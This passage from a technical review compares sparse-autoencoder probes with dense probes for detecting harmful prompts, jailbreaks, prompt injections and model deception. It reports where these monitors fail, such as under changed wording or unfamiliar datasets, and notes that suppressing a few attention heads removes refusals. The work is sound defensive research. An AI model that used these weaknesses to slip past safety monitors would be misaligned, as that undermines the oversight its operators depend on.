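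One possible flaw was the SAEs' training data. Google had trained the original SAEs on the chat model's activations on general text formatted as user prompts, rather than on real conversations. The team therefore trained new SAEs on chat data and also finetuned the old ones. Both approaches helped by similar amounts, especially with single features, but finetuning closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Resetting some of the features before finetuning made no clear difference. Adding the probe's training prompts to the finetuning data didn't either, so a lack of such prompts was probably not the SAEs' problem. However, the team warns that its setup may be too noisy to reveal small differences between SAEs.

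The reconstruction results show how misleading a test on familiar data can be. If the reported losses are in AUROC, like the team's other scores, the original SAEs raised the share of wrongly ranked harmful-harmless pairs from about one in 1,000 to about one in 20 on the OOD set. The loss on data like the training set was less than 4% of the OOD loss. Finetuning reduced the OOD loss by about a fifth but slightly increased the loss on familiar data.

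Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAEs discard relevant information. That is the simplest explanation, but the reconstructions might still contain the information, and the probe trained on them might have learned a direction that transfers less well. Training a new probe on reconstructions of the OOD prompts would distinguish the two explanations.

### How far one saturated test goes

The result covers one task on one model. With the dense probe at 0.999, an SAE probe had almost no room to do better, so the experiment could not have detected an advantage for SAEs on harder prompts. The data cleaning also helped the dense probe, which might otherwise have learned the formatting differences too and done worse on the OOD set. Smith and colleagues say this slightly biases the comparison against SAEs, although they think they could have found the same faults in the data in other ways.

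The team also describes adding jailbreaks to harmful prompts, but does not mention adding them to harmless ones, such as the bread recipe in the table above. A probe could therefore score well partly by recognising jailbreaks. That may be useful in a deployed filter, but it is a different skill from recognising harmful intent. Testing the probe on harmless requests inside jailbreaks would show how much it relied on the jailbreaks.

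Dense probes don't always handle jailbreaks this well. *Before the Last Token* (2026) tests probes that read only the final token and were trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts. The widest probe caught 78.0% of jailbreaks on a Llama model, 87.6% on a Mistral model and 55.7% on OLMo3. Wider probes did not reliably help, and on OLMo3 the narrowest caught 63.6%. The missed jailbreaks had activations with a smaller component along the direction that separates plain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The DeepMind probes had jailbreaks in their training data, which may explain much of the difference.

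### An SAE and a dense probe on 105,000 prompts

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) presents a larger and harder comparison, using about 105,000 prompts collected from 18 datasets. The malicious class is broader than harmful intent, covering indirect prompt injections and attempts to make a model reveal a password as well as harmful requests and jailbreaks.

After merging two datasets that were nearly alike, Fomin left out each dataset in turn, trained each probe on the rest, and tested it on the one left out. On Llama-3.1-8B, a dense probe had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but only 0.912 when the test dataset was new. One reason for the gap is that many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe can get the label right by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's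 dataset was right 96.6% of the time using SAE features and 89.1% of the time using the dense probe's input activations.

The SAE probe scored 0.838 on new datasets, well below the dense probe's 0.912. It used all 131,072 features, so the comparison tests the SAE's whole representation rather than a short list of features that a person could check. The SAE was applied at layer 27 and the dense probe at layer 31, but this doesn't explain the difference, because a dense probe at layer 27 was about as accurate as the one at layer 31.

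The results for individual datasets are less one-sided. The SAE probe was more accurate on 9 of the 17, and most of the dense probe's lead came from one large dataset of injections hidden in emails, code and tables. There the dense probe got 63.1% right and the SAE probe 26.1%. That dataset alone accounts for nearly three quarters of the overall difference in accuracy. On the datasets closest to harmful intent, the two were much closer:

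| Dataset left out of training | Dense probe | SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 42.8% | 36.2% |
| WildJailbreak (mostly jailbreaks) | 78.6% | 80.7% |
| Injections in emails, code and tables | 63.1% | 26.1% |

On Gemma-3-27B, the SAE probe was more accurate than the dense probe at a fixed cut-off of 0.5 (76.2% against 68.3%). But the dense probe's AUROC on Gemma was 0.920, slightly higher than on Llama, where its accuracy was 81.8%. On Gemma, the dense probe evidently ranked prompts well, but 0.5 was a poor cut-off for its scores. The SAE probe may therefore have been more accurate because the cut-off suited its scores better, rather than because it ranked prompts better. In a partial run on Llama-3.3-70B, the dense probe was slightly more accurate at the same layer (83.0% against 81.2%).

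The HarmBench row is also relevant to the DeepMind experiment. Both probes missed most HarmBench prompts when HarmBench was left out of training, although reading a later token raised the dense probe's detection rate to 65%. DeepMind trained on HarmBench and tested partly on AdvBench, which Fomin found to be close to HarmBench in activation space. Accuracy across the two datasets was 71.1% when each was left out of training separately, but 44.6% when both were left out together. AdvBench is therefore a fairly easy OOD test for a probe trained on HarmBench. This doesn't invalidate DeepMind's comparison, because the SAE probes were also trained on HarmBench and still did worse, but the 0.999 is a poor predictor of how a dense probe would do on an unfamiliar source.

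### Learning only from safe data

All these probes need examples of what they should catch, and attackers keep inventing new wordings. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tried to avoid this problem by modelling only safe data and flagging whatever looks unusual. This approach, called anomaly detection, tends to work badly on long lists of numbers, because an example can be unusual in so many ways.

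The proposed solution relies on "local sparsity", meaning that similar texts mostly activate the same few SAE features. Each neighbourhood of safe texts therefore varies in only a few ways. On Llama-3-8B, 72 directions were needed to cover 90% of the variance in the SAE features of all the safe data, but a typical cluster needed only 22 when the measurement was restricted to its most common features.

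The simpler of their two detectors works as follows:

1. Record the model's activation at the last token of its response, for about 206,000 safe examples, and encode each activation with an SAE of 16,384 features.
2. Sort the encoded examples into 50 to 200 clusters and compute the centre μ of each.
3. Keep only the features that are active most often across the safe data. This list is the mask, M.
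4. For a new example z, find the nearest cluster centre and add up the differences from it over the features in M:

s = Σ |zⱼ − μⱼ|, for j in M

5. Flag the example if s is above a threshold.

For example, suppose the mask has three features, with cooking answers centred on (2, 0, 1) and coding answers on (0, 3, 1). A new answer at (2, 0, 2) is nearest to cooking and scores 1. An answer at (1, 1, 4) is also nearest to cooking but scores 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, so a threshold of 3 would flag it. The score doesn't show whether the second answer is about poison or school chemistry.

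The mask would leave out a feature that is active only on harmful text, because that feature would be rare in the safe data. The detector therefore doesn't use a "harmful request" feature and instead relies on unusual values of common features. The second detector learns a mask and a small adjustment to the SAE for each cluster, then flags examples that the adjusted SAE reconstructs badly.

Chen and colleagues tested the detectors on requests for harmful content, hateful language and a pool of eight kinds of attack. These are the average AUROCs on five models with at least 8 billion parameters:

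| Detector | Needs unsafe labels? | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Dense probe | yes | 0.986 |
| SAE with learned masks | no | 0.909 |
| SAE with one shared mask | no | 0.904 |
| Gaussian mixture on raw activations | no | 0.903 |
| Distance from one overall average, on raw activations | no | 0.893 |
| SAE with a separate frequency mask for each cluster | no | 0.790 |

The SAE detectors work without unsafe examples, but they barely beat a Gaussian mixture, a standard statistical model that describes the data as overlapping bell-shaped clouds and needs no SAE. The last row also fits the theory poorly. Choosing common features separately in each cluster is the most direct way to use local sparsity, but it did much worse than using one list for all clusters. On a sixth, smaller model, no method without unsafe labels reached 0.80.

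Chen and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of safe examples the simpler detector needs to find the right mask grows only with the logarithm of the number of SAE features, so a very large dictionary does little harm. The theorem covers how accurately the detector learns the pattern of safe data but, as they acknowledge, not whether unsafe data departs from that pattern.

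The main practical weakness is that new harmless material is unusual too. When the test included two harmless datasets from outside the training data, the simpler detector's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model. On three of the six models, it generally ranked harmless examples as more suspicious than unsafe ones.

Chen and colleagues could repair this with labelled examples. Unsafe examples and new harmless examples gathered in different clusters, so the researchers rescaled the scores separately in each cluster. With labels for 1% of the unsafe data (about 3,100 examples) and 1% of the new harmless data, both detectors reached AUROCs between 0.962 and 0.990. DeepMind's whole training set had only 4,046 examples, so with that many labels the method has lost its main advantage over a dense probe. With only about ten labelled examples of each kind, a more relevant case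 for someone who has just discovered a new attack, the simpler detector still reached 0.730 to 0.892. The labelled harmless examples came from the same two datasets as the test, so a third unfamiliar subject could cause the same problem.

The detector also differs from DeepMind's in what it counts as unsafe. Its safe data includes attacks that the model correctly refused, so a refused request for a bomb recipe counts as safe even though it has harmful intent by DeepMind's definition. The detector also reads the end of the response, so it can't stop the model from starting to answer.

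### Reading attention heads

People can inspect a model's attention heads as well as its SAE features. Each layer has several heads, which work independently of one another. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, studied what happens to these heads when a jailbreak succeeds. Out of about 10,000 attack prompts, they found 176 for which Llama-3-8B refused the plain request but complied with the attack.

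One study measured how much each attention head contributed to the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. In the first 13 layers, 21 heads contributed less during jailbreak attacks and 17 contributed more. Suppressing eight of those 21 heads raised compliance with harmful requests from about 0% to 95%, even without a jailbreak. But the middle layers still responded to harmful requests inside successful jailbreaks, which helps explain how a probe can recognise harmful intent in a prompt that the model obeys.

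Their detector measures every attention head's contribution at the end of the instruction, in standard deviations from its average on harmless prompts. It keeps the components that separate harmful from harmless prompts well. For each new prompt, it averages the m highest values among these components and flags the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold. The authors call the method training-free because it fits no weights. It still needs labelled harmful and harmless prompts to find the refusal direction, select the components, and set m and the threshold, so it needs much the same data as a dense probe.

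The signal was often spread across many components. The best setting for Llama-3-8B used an average of 875 of 1,055 candidate components, although Gemma-2-27B needed only 38 of 952. On ten benchmarks, the Llama-3-8B detector had an average macro-F1 of 0.888, compared with 0.880 for WildGuard, a separate model trained for moderation. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent one for harmless prompts.) The detectors built on the other six models scored between 0.752 and 0.860. All seven detectors did better than relying on the underlying model's own refusals.

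On a benchmark of difficult harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the Llama-3-8B detector correctly passed only 41.8% and flagged the rest. Llama's own refusals passed 32.9%, and two other detection methods that need no training also did worse than the detector. The heads that responded more strongly under attack were responding to the wording of the jailbreak itself, so the detector may also flag harmless requests inside jailbreak wrappers. Yin, Han and Li compared their method with refusals, moderation models and other training-free detectors, but not with a dense probe on the same labels. The results therefore support using internal signals for moderation but don't show that heads are the best place to read them.

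### Probes for deception

Probes can also be used to detect when a model is deceiving its user, in which case the label describes the model's response rather than the user's request. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, compared SAE probes with linear probes on this task, and Smith and colleagues report that the linear probes did better. For one of its probes, Apollo asks the model whether its last response was deceptive, fills in "No" as the answer, and reads the activations at that point. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), Apollo found that this probe separated deceptive responses from honest controls almost perfectly.

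Moustafa and colleagues ran their own comparison on Gemma-2-27B, giving dense and SAE probes the same layer and the same 1,000 training examples. They then tested the probes on four quite different kinds of lie:

| Type of lie | Dense probe, AUROC | SAE probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about the model itself | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
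| Choosing wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something dangerous | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The near-tie is weak evidence for SAEs, because both probes failed on three of the four tests. Apollo's follow-up question did no better overall, scoring between 0.43 and 0.58 on dense activations. But when Moustafa and colleagues trained a new follow-up probe on half of each test set and scored it on the other half, both the dense and SAE versions reached 0.61 to 0.92. The SAE had therefore kept nearly all the information that a linear probe could use, and the earlier probes failed because they did not transfer from one kind of lie to another.

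Other evidence fits this explanation. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites recent findings that models may represent different forms of deception differently, and suggests that a universal detector would need more varied training data and more flexible probes. Probes can do well on a narrower target. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for one form of deception, falsification by AI agents, reached an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of cases at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns.

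## Whether sparse features add anything to an ordinary classifier

A dense probe can use anything in an activation that a linear classifier can read, whereas an SAE probe works from a lossy re-encoding of that activation. Researchers didn't expect the SAE probe to win with plenty of clean training data, but they hoped it would when examples are few, labels are wrong or test prompts differ from the training data. Since 2024, several groups have tested this on tasks ranging from grammar to bioweapons.

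### Why sparsity might help

The argument for SAE probes has four premises:

1. The target, such as harmful intent, is a simple function of a few concepts.
2. The SAE has a feature for each of those concepts.
3. A classifier limited to a few features will pick those features rather than ones for spurious correlations.
4. A dense probe, with thousands of weights to fit, will overfit, meaning that it learns accidents of the training examples, or it will pick up faint spurious patterns.

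If all four are true, a sparse probe should lose less accuracy than a dense one on new data. Smith and colleagues had thought of harmful intent as a combination of concepts such as danger, violence and profanity, and phrasing typical of people who want to do harm or break a model's rules.

Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels made this argument more quantitatively in a 2024 post, *SAE Probing*. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has about 3,500 numbers, but an SAE has roughly a tenth as many features active on any one token, so a probe should need fewer examples to find the right combination. They also expected sparse probes to cope better with wrong labels. If a probe for grammatical sentences can use little besides a grammar feature, it has no way to fit the mistakes.

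### The quiver of arrows

In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues followed this post with the widest test so far. They trained probes on 113 yes-or-no datasets, using activations from the last token of each prompt at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where ordinary probes did best. As baselines, they trained five standard classifiers on the raw activations, with ten settings of each: logistic regression, logistic regression on only the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on 16 or 128 features from SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million features.

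With 113 datasets and many probes, an SAE probe is bound to come first somewhere. To avoid counting lucky wins, the researchers used a rule they call the "quiver of arrows". It treats each method as an arrow and asks whether a practitioner who adds SAE probes to the quiver ends up with better results. The practitioner picks whichever method has the highest AUROC on validation data, which are labelled examples held back from training, and only then looks at the test score. The gain from SAE probes is

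gain = (test score of the method picked with SAE probes available) − (test score of the method picked without them)

Three invented datasets show how the rule works:

| Dataset | Best baseline (validation, test) | SAE probe (validation, test) | Method picked | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.88 | 0.91, 0.86 | SAE probe | −0.02 |
| B | 0.85, 0.80 | 0.88, 0.84 | SAE probe | +0.04 |
| C | 0.92, 0.90 | 0.91, 0.93 | Baseline | 0 |

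The average gain is about 0.007. On dataset C the SAE probe would have done better, but the practitioner could not have known that. Someone who took the higher test score on each dataset would report an average gain of 0.023, more than three times as much, but nobody could obtain that gain in practice.

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets. When the method for each dataset was chosen by validation score, adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score. The test score doesn't change where a baseline is still chosen, so the loss must come from those 14 datasets, where the SAE probes beat the baselines on validation data but did worse on average on test data.

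The rule may be a little unfair to SAEs because the quiver includes several SAE probes, and each is another chance for a probe to do well on validation data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found that the best SAE probe also lost to the best baseline when they compared test scores directly. They had also used test scores to choose which SAEs and values of k to carry forward, which if anything helped the SAE probes. On Llama-3.1-8B, SAE probes again brought no overall improvement, although they did clearly better on a few datasets.

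### Few examples, rare classes and wrong labels

The argument for sparse probes is mainly that they should help under harder conditions, so the researchers tested three. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and the share of flipped training labels from none to half.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting, even though the quiver rule picked them on up to 40 datasets in some conditions. These counts mean little at the smallest training sizes, where most methods had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE probe. The quiver rule doesn't work for flipped labels, because the validation labels are wrong too. For that condition, the researchers compared ordinary logistic regression with a single SAE probe, which used 128 features from the smallest SAE.

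These results reversed the conclusion of the 2024 post. Using over 60 datasets, Kantamneni and Engels had reported that SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of comparisons across training sizes, and in 35% with fewer than 34 examples. With 30% of the labels flipped, SAE probes won on over 40% of datasets, and with more noise they won on over 60%. They concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's tools, but a note now at the top of the post withdraws that conclusion.

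Part of the reversal comes from how the two studies count. A method can win 35% of the time without being better on average, and the post reported that SAE probes both won and lost by their largest margins when data was scarce. A practitioner who can't tell in advance which datasets will suit the SAE can expect only the average result, which was no better. The difference in counting doesn't explain the reversal on wrong labels, where the post found that SAE probes won most of the time. But the later study used an SAE with 16,000 features for that comparison, while the post used one with a million and found that the largest SAE generally worked best. The negative result on label noise is therefore less secure than the one on scarce data, where the later study also included large SAEs.

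### Shifted prompts and a pruning test

For their fourth condition, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on ordinary data and tested them on altered versions of eight datasets. They changed the language of the prompts in three datasets, and in others they altered the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The SAE probes often transferred worse than logistic regression.

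If the SAE probes had failed because they relied on spurious features, removing those features should help. The researchers tested this on three datasets where SAE probes had done badly. They took the eight features whose average values differed most between the classes and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe each one. OpenAI's o1 model then ranked the descriptions by relevance, with instructions to rank features lower if the distribution shift would make them unreliable. The researchers then built probes on the top-ranked feature, the top two, and so on up to all eight.

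Pruning from eight features to one raised the OOD score by 0.024 on a dataset about whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", and by 0.052 on one about logical entailment. On the third dataset, about whether a historical figure was a politician, the paper's main text reports that pruning increased the score by 0.077. But the main text also concludes that this task needs all eight features, and the appendix describes this as the dataset where pruning failed, so the 0.077 change was almost certainly a decrease.

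Even when pruning helped, it recovered little. The top-ranked "living room" feature had a nearly perfect AUROC on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones, a drop many times larger than any gain from pruning. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French. The SAE had learned a feature for the English phrase, but the test required one for the idea in any language, so the drop was not due to a spurious feature.

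The ranking was also unreliable. On the same dataset, o1 ranked a feature for laboratory equipment last, yet it had the highest OOD score of the eight, at 0.648. Either the feature's description was wrong or the feature picked up an accidental pattern in the French test set.

The language changes limit what this test shows. The earlier post attributed similar failures to the SAEs' mostly English training text, and found SAE and ordinary probes within the margin of error of each other on most of the other shifted tasks. A good part of the SAE probes' trouble with shifted prompts may therefore come from the text Google trained these particular SAEs on.

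### Reading the whole prompt

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a better result for SAEs, on a task closer to real use, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024). They trained classifiers to tell harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. The training prompts were synthetic, and the SAEs' training data included extra biology text. The researchers presented the work as preliminary.

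Their SAE classifiers matched or slightly beat classifiers on raw activations on most of the synthetic test sets. They had the clearest advantage on prompts translated into other languages or written in encodings such as base64, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.90 for the raw-activation classifier. This is the opposite of the "living room" result. The studies differ in the model, the SAE's training text and the number of features the classifier could use, and any of these could explain the difference in results. On another test set, called "human", a raw-activation classifier that read only the last token did best.

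Max pooling over the prompt's tokens was the most important choice. Without it, the SAE classifiers lost their lead on the synthetic data. Kantamneni and colleagues objected that Bricken and colleagues had also max-pooled the raw activations, taking each dimension's highest value across tokens, and that this is a poor way to pool them.

Max pooling can erase the signal a probe needs. Suppose a prompt has two tokens with the activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the signal is the first number minus the second. The tokens score 3 and −3, but max pooling produces (3, 3), an activation that neither token had, which scores 0. A prompt whose activations are all (0, 0) also scores 0, so their pooled scores don't distinguish them. An SAE feature loses less information in max pooling because it is usually zero and its high values are meaningful on their own. A high value after pooling shows that the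 feature was active somewhere in the prompt.

A fairer baseline would learn where in the prompt to look. Kantamneni and colleagues used an attention probe, which learns two directions, q and v. The first sets how much weight each token gets, and the second reads the evidence from it:

score = Σₜ aₜ(xₜ · v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

Suppose only the middle token of a three-token prompt carries evidence of harm, so that xₜ · v is 0, 5 and 0 for the three tokens. If xₜ · q is 0, 4 and 0, the middle token gets about 96% of the weight and the prompt scores 4.8. A probe on only the last token would score the prompt 0, and a plain average over the tokens would score it 1.7.

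The researchers compared these methods on a random sample of their datasets, using 128 features for the SAE probes:

| SAE probe | Baseline | Share of datasets where the SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max pooling over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Max pooling or last token | Attention probe or last token | 8.7% |

Most of the SAEs' apparent benefit in the second row came from reading more of the prompt, and over half of that benefit disappeared against the attention probe. The paper reports using 60 datasets, but the percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the last drop may amount to only five datasets. The SAE probes also had no attention pooling, although Bricken and colleagues had suggested that it might help features and raw activations alike. Kantamneni and Engels write in a follow-up post that promising SAE results kept disappearing in their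 project once they had worked hard enough on the baseline.

The same issue affects the most favourable published comparison. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, report that SAE features outperform ordinary probes on tasks such as detecting jailbreaks and toxic language. They add up each feature's values over all the tokens, set totals above 1 to 1 and the rest to 0, and fit a logistic regression on all the features. Their ordinary probe uses only the last token, so it misses information from earlier in the prompt unless the model has already carried that information forward.

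The size of the SAE features' advantage varies across the paper's results. In the experiment that varied the amount of training data for detecting toxic language, the SAE features had F1 scores of about 0.85 to 0.90, against 0.80 to 0.85 for the ordinary probe. The differences were much smaller in the detailed table for toxicity across languages, which has 12 comparisons covering two models, three layers, and original and translated text. The SAE features were ahead in seven, behind in four and level in one, and no difference was larger than 0.014. At the best layer of Gemma 2 9B, for example, the SAE features scored 0.794 and the ordinary probe 0.792.

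When Kantamneni and colleagues replaced feature values with ones and zeros in their own pooled experiment, the SAE probes got worse. They used 128 features and max pooling, while Gallifant and colleagues used every feature and sum pooling, so this isn't an exact replication. Gallifant and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may depend on the task and on how one selects features. The argument for sparse probes depends on using only a few features, so a classifier that uses all 16,000 or 131,000 doesn't test it.

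### Where the argument breaks

Smith and colleagues offered several explanations for why their sparse probes failed on harmful intent, and these closely match the four premises.

Harmful intent may not be a function of a few concepts. In that case, even an SAE whose features match the model's own concepts exactly would not allow an accurate sparse probe. One result from the 113 datasets fits this explanation. On almost all of them, SAE probes kept improving, usually smoothly, as Kantamneni and colleagues raised the number of features up to 512. If a task depended on three or four concepts and the SAE had a feature for each, the score should level off after three or four features. Bricken and colleagues also trained decision trees on SAE features. A tree is the kind of simple rule the first premise describes, and one small example used only three features, including one for mentions of dangerous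 pathogens. The trees were easy to read but did worse than logistic regression.

The same evidence could also mean that the concepts are simple but the SAE has missed them or failed to learn them cleanly. The "living room" feature is a clear case. More generally, Leask and colleagues found that larger SAEs contain features for things that smaller ones miss, and that many features in the larger SAEs can be broken down further. A feature for Einstein, for example, splits into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A small SAE may therefore lack the concept that a probe limited to a few features needs, and a large one may represent it at a level of detail that doesn't suit the task.

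Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on only the residual, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. It did about as well as the classifiers trained on SAE features or on whole activations, so the information about harm was not confined to the features. The researchers suspect that shrinkage from the L1 penalty leaves a faint copy of each feature in the residual.

Smith and colleagues think a mix of these causes is likely. Better SAEs could repair a missing or blurred feature, but they would not help if no small set of concepts can express the target.

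The third premise, that a sparse probe relies on true signals rather than spurious ones, has little support. An SAE learns whatever features help to reconstruct activations, and these can represent punctuation or text length as well as violence. Kantamneni and colleagues found a single feature with an AUROC of about 0.99 on each of three datasets that sort news stories by topic. Its description mentioned mathematical and programming notation, and the researchers concluded that it was separating the texts by length. Similarly, the biology classifiers often gave a large "harmless" weight to a feature that is active on instructions for formatting academic papers. When Bricken and colleagues added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, making 900 altered prompts, the classifier classified almost all of them as harmless. The classifier on raw activations made the same mistake, so sparse features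 were no more robust to this spurious signal.

Dense probes overfit less than the fourth premise implies. In DeepMind's experiment, dense and k-sparse probes both classified new prompts from the training sources almost perfectly, so neither had learned much noise. Logistic regression in these studies also penalizes large weights, which limits overfitting in a probe with thousands of inputs, and the researchers tune this penalty on validation data.

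Sparse probes can overfit too, because someone has to choose the features. If an SAE has 1,000 features that are each active on 5% of prompts regardless of label, and there are two positive and two negative training examples, the chance that a given feature is active on both positives and neither negative is 0.05² × 0.95², or about 0.0023. So about two of the 1,000 will separate the classes perfectly by accident. With five examples of each class this almost never happens, but the dense probe then has more data too.

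### What a loss says about the SAE

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in the discussion of the DeepMind post that experiments of this kind test the wrong thing. They test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. In Marks's view, sparse probes might generalise no better than dense ones even if an SAE broke activations into human-understandable features with nothing missing. Marks valued the negative results but read them as showing a limit of interpretability in general, in a setting where there had been little reason to expect it to help.

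The earlier example with four invented prompts supports the objection. All three features were clean and correctly named, yet the one-feature rule still picked the question mark. Smith and colleagues similarly concede that they have become much less sure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a dense probe on unfamiliar data.

Neel Nanda, who worked on both the DeepMind experiment and the 113-dataset study, argued that if the case for SAEs is that they are useful, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. Nanda would have been content with SAE probes that came close to the dense probe. A large gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a real concept for the model or because the SAEs were poor. Nanda added that the team had also lost confidence in SAEs because other attempts at practical tasks had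 failed, known flaws had accumulated, and the few successes seemed contrived or concerned discovery. Peng and colleagues base their position on the distinction between discovering concepts and using known ones, and accept that SAEs may be less effective for known concepts.

Marks is right that poor transfer alone doesn't show the SAE is at fault, since the argument would fail even with a perfect SAE if any of the other three premises were false. But DeepMind also found that no single feature could fit even the training set. This is more direct evidence of a problem because it doesn't depend on any theory of how classifiers generalise, though it doesn't settle which half of Nanda's explanation is correct.

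Marks also proposed a fair test of interpretability, in which a person uses their understanding of the features to choose which ones a classifier may use. Marks and other researchers had done this with a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies and had come to rely on gender. They switched off the features related to gender, without needing data in which gender and profession were not correlated. A dense probe offers no obvious way to do that. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, and Marks accepted that the task had been easier than it seemed. The pruning test on shifted prompts was similar, but o1 chose the features instead of a person, and the gains were small. DeepMind's data cleaning was in effect pruning too, but it helped both kinds of probe.

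Another commenter on the post suggested that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the one in the labels. If the two disagree on 2% of prompts, an SAE feature that captures the model's concept perfectly will be marked wrong on those prompts. A dense probe trained on the labels can adjust its direction towards the labellers' definition. On a task where the dense probe scores 0.999, that would be enough for the SAE to score lower, even though it had described the model correctly.

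With a mismatch that small, a single feature would still classify the training data almost perfectly, which isn't what DeepMind saw. The mismatch could be larger, but the dense probe also did well on harmful and harmless prompts from new sources, so what it learned from the labels was not specific to one dataset's definition of harm.

The commenter suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse, because there the model's concept is the one that matters. In a roughly similar experiment, Gallifant and colleagues predicted correctness rather than refusal, using SAE features of a question to predict whether the chat version of Gemma 2 9B would answer it correctly. The features generally did better than a dense probe on the last token, with F1 scores above 0.8 when the prompt included accurate background information. However, features from the much smaller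 Gemma 2 2B predicted the larger model's success about as well as its own features did, and sometimes better. The classifiers were probably relying mostly on how hard the question was and what the background text contained, which both models could represent, rather than on concepts peculiar to the larger model.

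## From a high test score to a working detector

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks prompts, but whoever runs a detector must also choose a threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that any threshold will work well on real traffic. Even the probe that scored 0.999 on harmful intent could produce mostly false alarms if harmful prompts were rare enough.

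### Thresholds and rare events

Recall is the share of unsafe prompts that a detector flags at a given threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of safe prompts that it flags, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. When unsafe prompts are rarer, recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, but precision falls.

Suppose a detector has 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and one query in 1,000 is unsafe. Out of 100,000 queries, the counts are:

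| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Safe | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are correct, so the precision is about 9%. On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, the same detector would have a precision of 99%. If π is the share of queries that are unsafe, R is the recall and F is the false-positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

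If one query in 1,000 is unsafe, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct. Whether it is acceptable for only 9% of alarms to be correct depends on what an alarm does. If it blocks the query, the system refuses ten harmless queries for every unsafe one it stops. If it only triggers a closer check, the operator checks about 1% of the traffic and still finds nearly all the unsafe queries.

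AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it is weak evidence about performance at very low false-positive rates. Suppose two detectors both have an AUROC of 0.999. With detector A, 90% of unsafe prompts score above every safe prompt, and the other 10% score above 99% of the safe ones, which gives 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.999. With detector B, every unsafe prompt scores above 99.9% of the safe prompts but below the remaining 0.1%. If the operator can accept false alarms on at most 0.05% of safe prompts, A catches at least 90% of the unsafe prompts and B catches none.

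Measuring a low false-positive rate takes a lot of data. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test with 1,000 safe prompts has a 37% chance of producing no false alarms.

### The same request in a different wrapper

People usually set a threshold on validation data and keep it fixed. In Fomin's comparison, a dense probe on Gemma ranked prompts from new datasets well but classified many of them wrongly at a threshold of 0.5. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a much smaller change, varying only the context, formatting or wording of the same request.

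They took 1,800 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, from the labelled collection WildGuardMix, and used 1,200 for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing. Their probes, which they call safety readouts, were logistic regressions on the SAE features of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. With a penalty on the weights, the Gemma probe used 415 features and the Llama probe used 862. They chose each threshold so that the probe would flag at most 5% of the harmless validation prompts.

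They then altered the test prompts in six ways. Four added material around the request: an irrelevant sentence, a distracting instruction, an instruction about how to respond, or a label such as "Prompt:". The other two inserted punctuation or replaced a few words.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on unaltered test prompts | 0.941 | 0.919 |
| Harmless test prompts flagged | 7.3% | 6.0% |
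| Harmful test prompts missed | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| AUROC on altered prompts | 0.926 to 0.938 | 0.906 to 0.923 |
| Decisions that changed after alteration | 4.2% to 8.0% | 5.5% to 9.5% |

Both probes exceeded the 5% false-positive target even on unaltered prompts. This could be chance, because 7.3% of 150 harmless prompts is 11, and a true rate of 5% would produce seven or eight on average. The bigger problem is that the Llama probe missed a third of the harmful requests at this threshold, despite an AUROC of 0.919.

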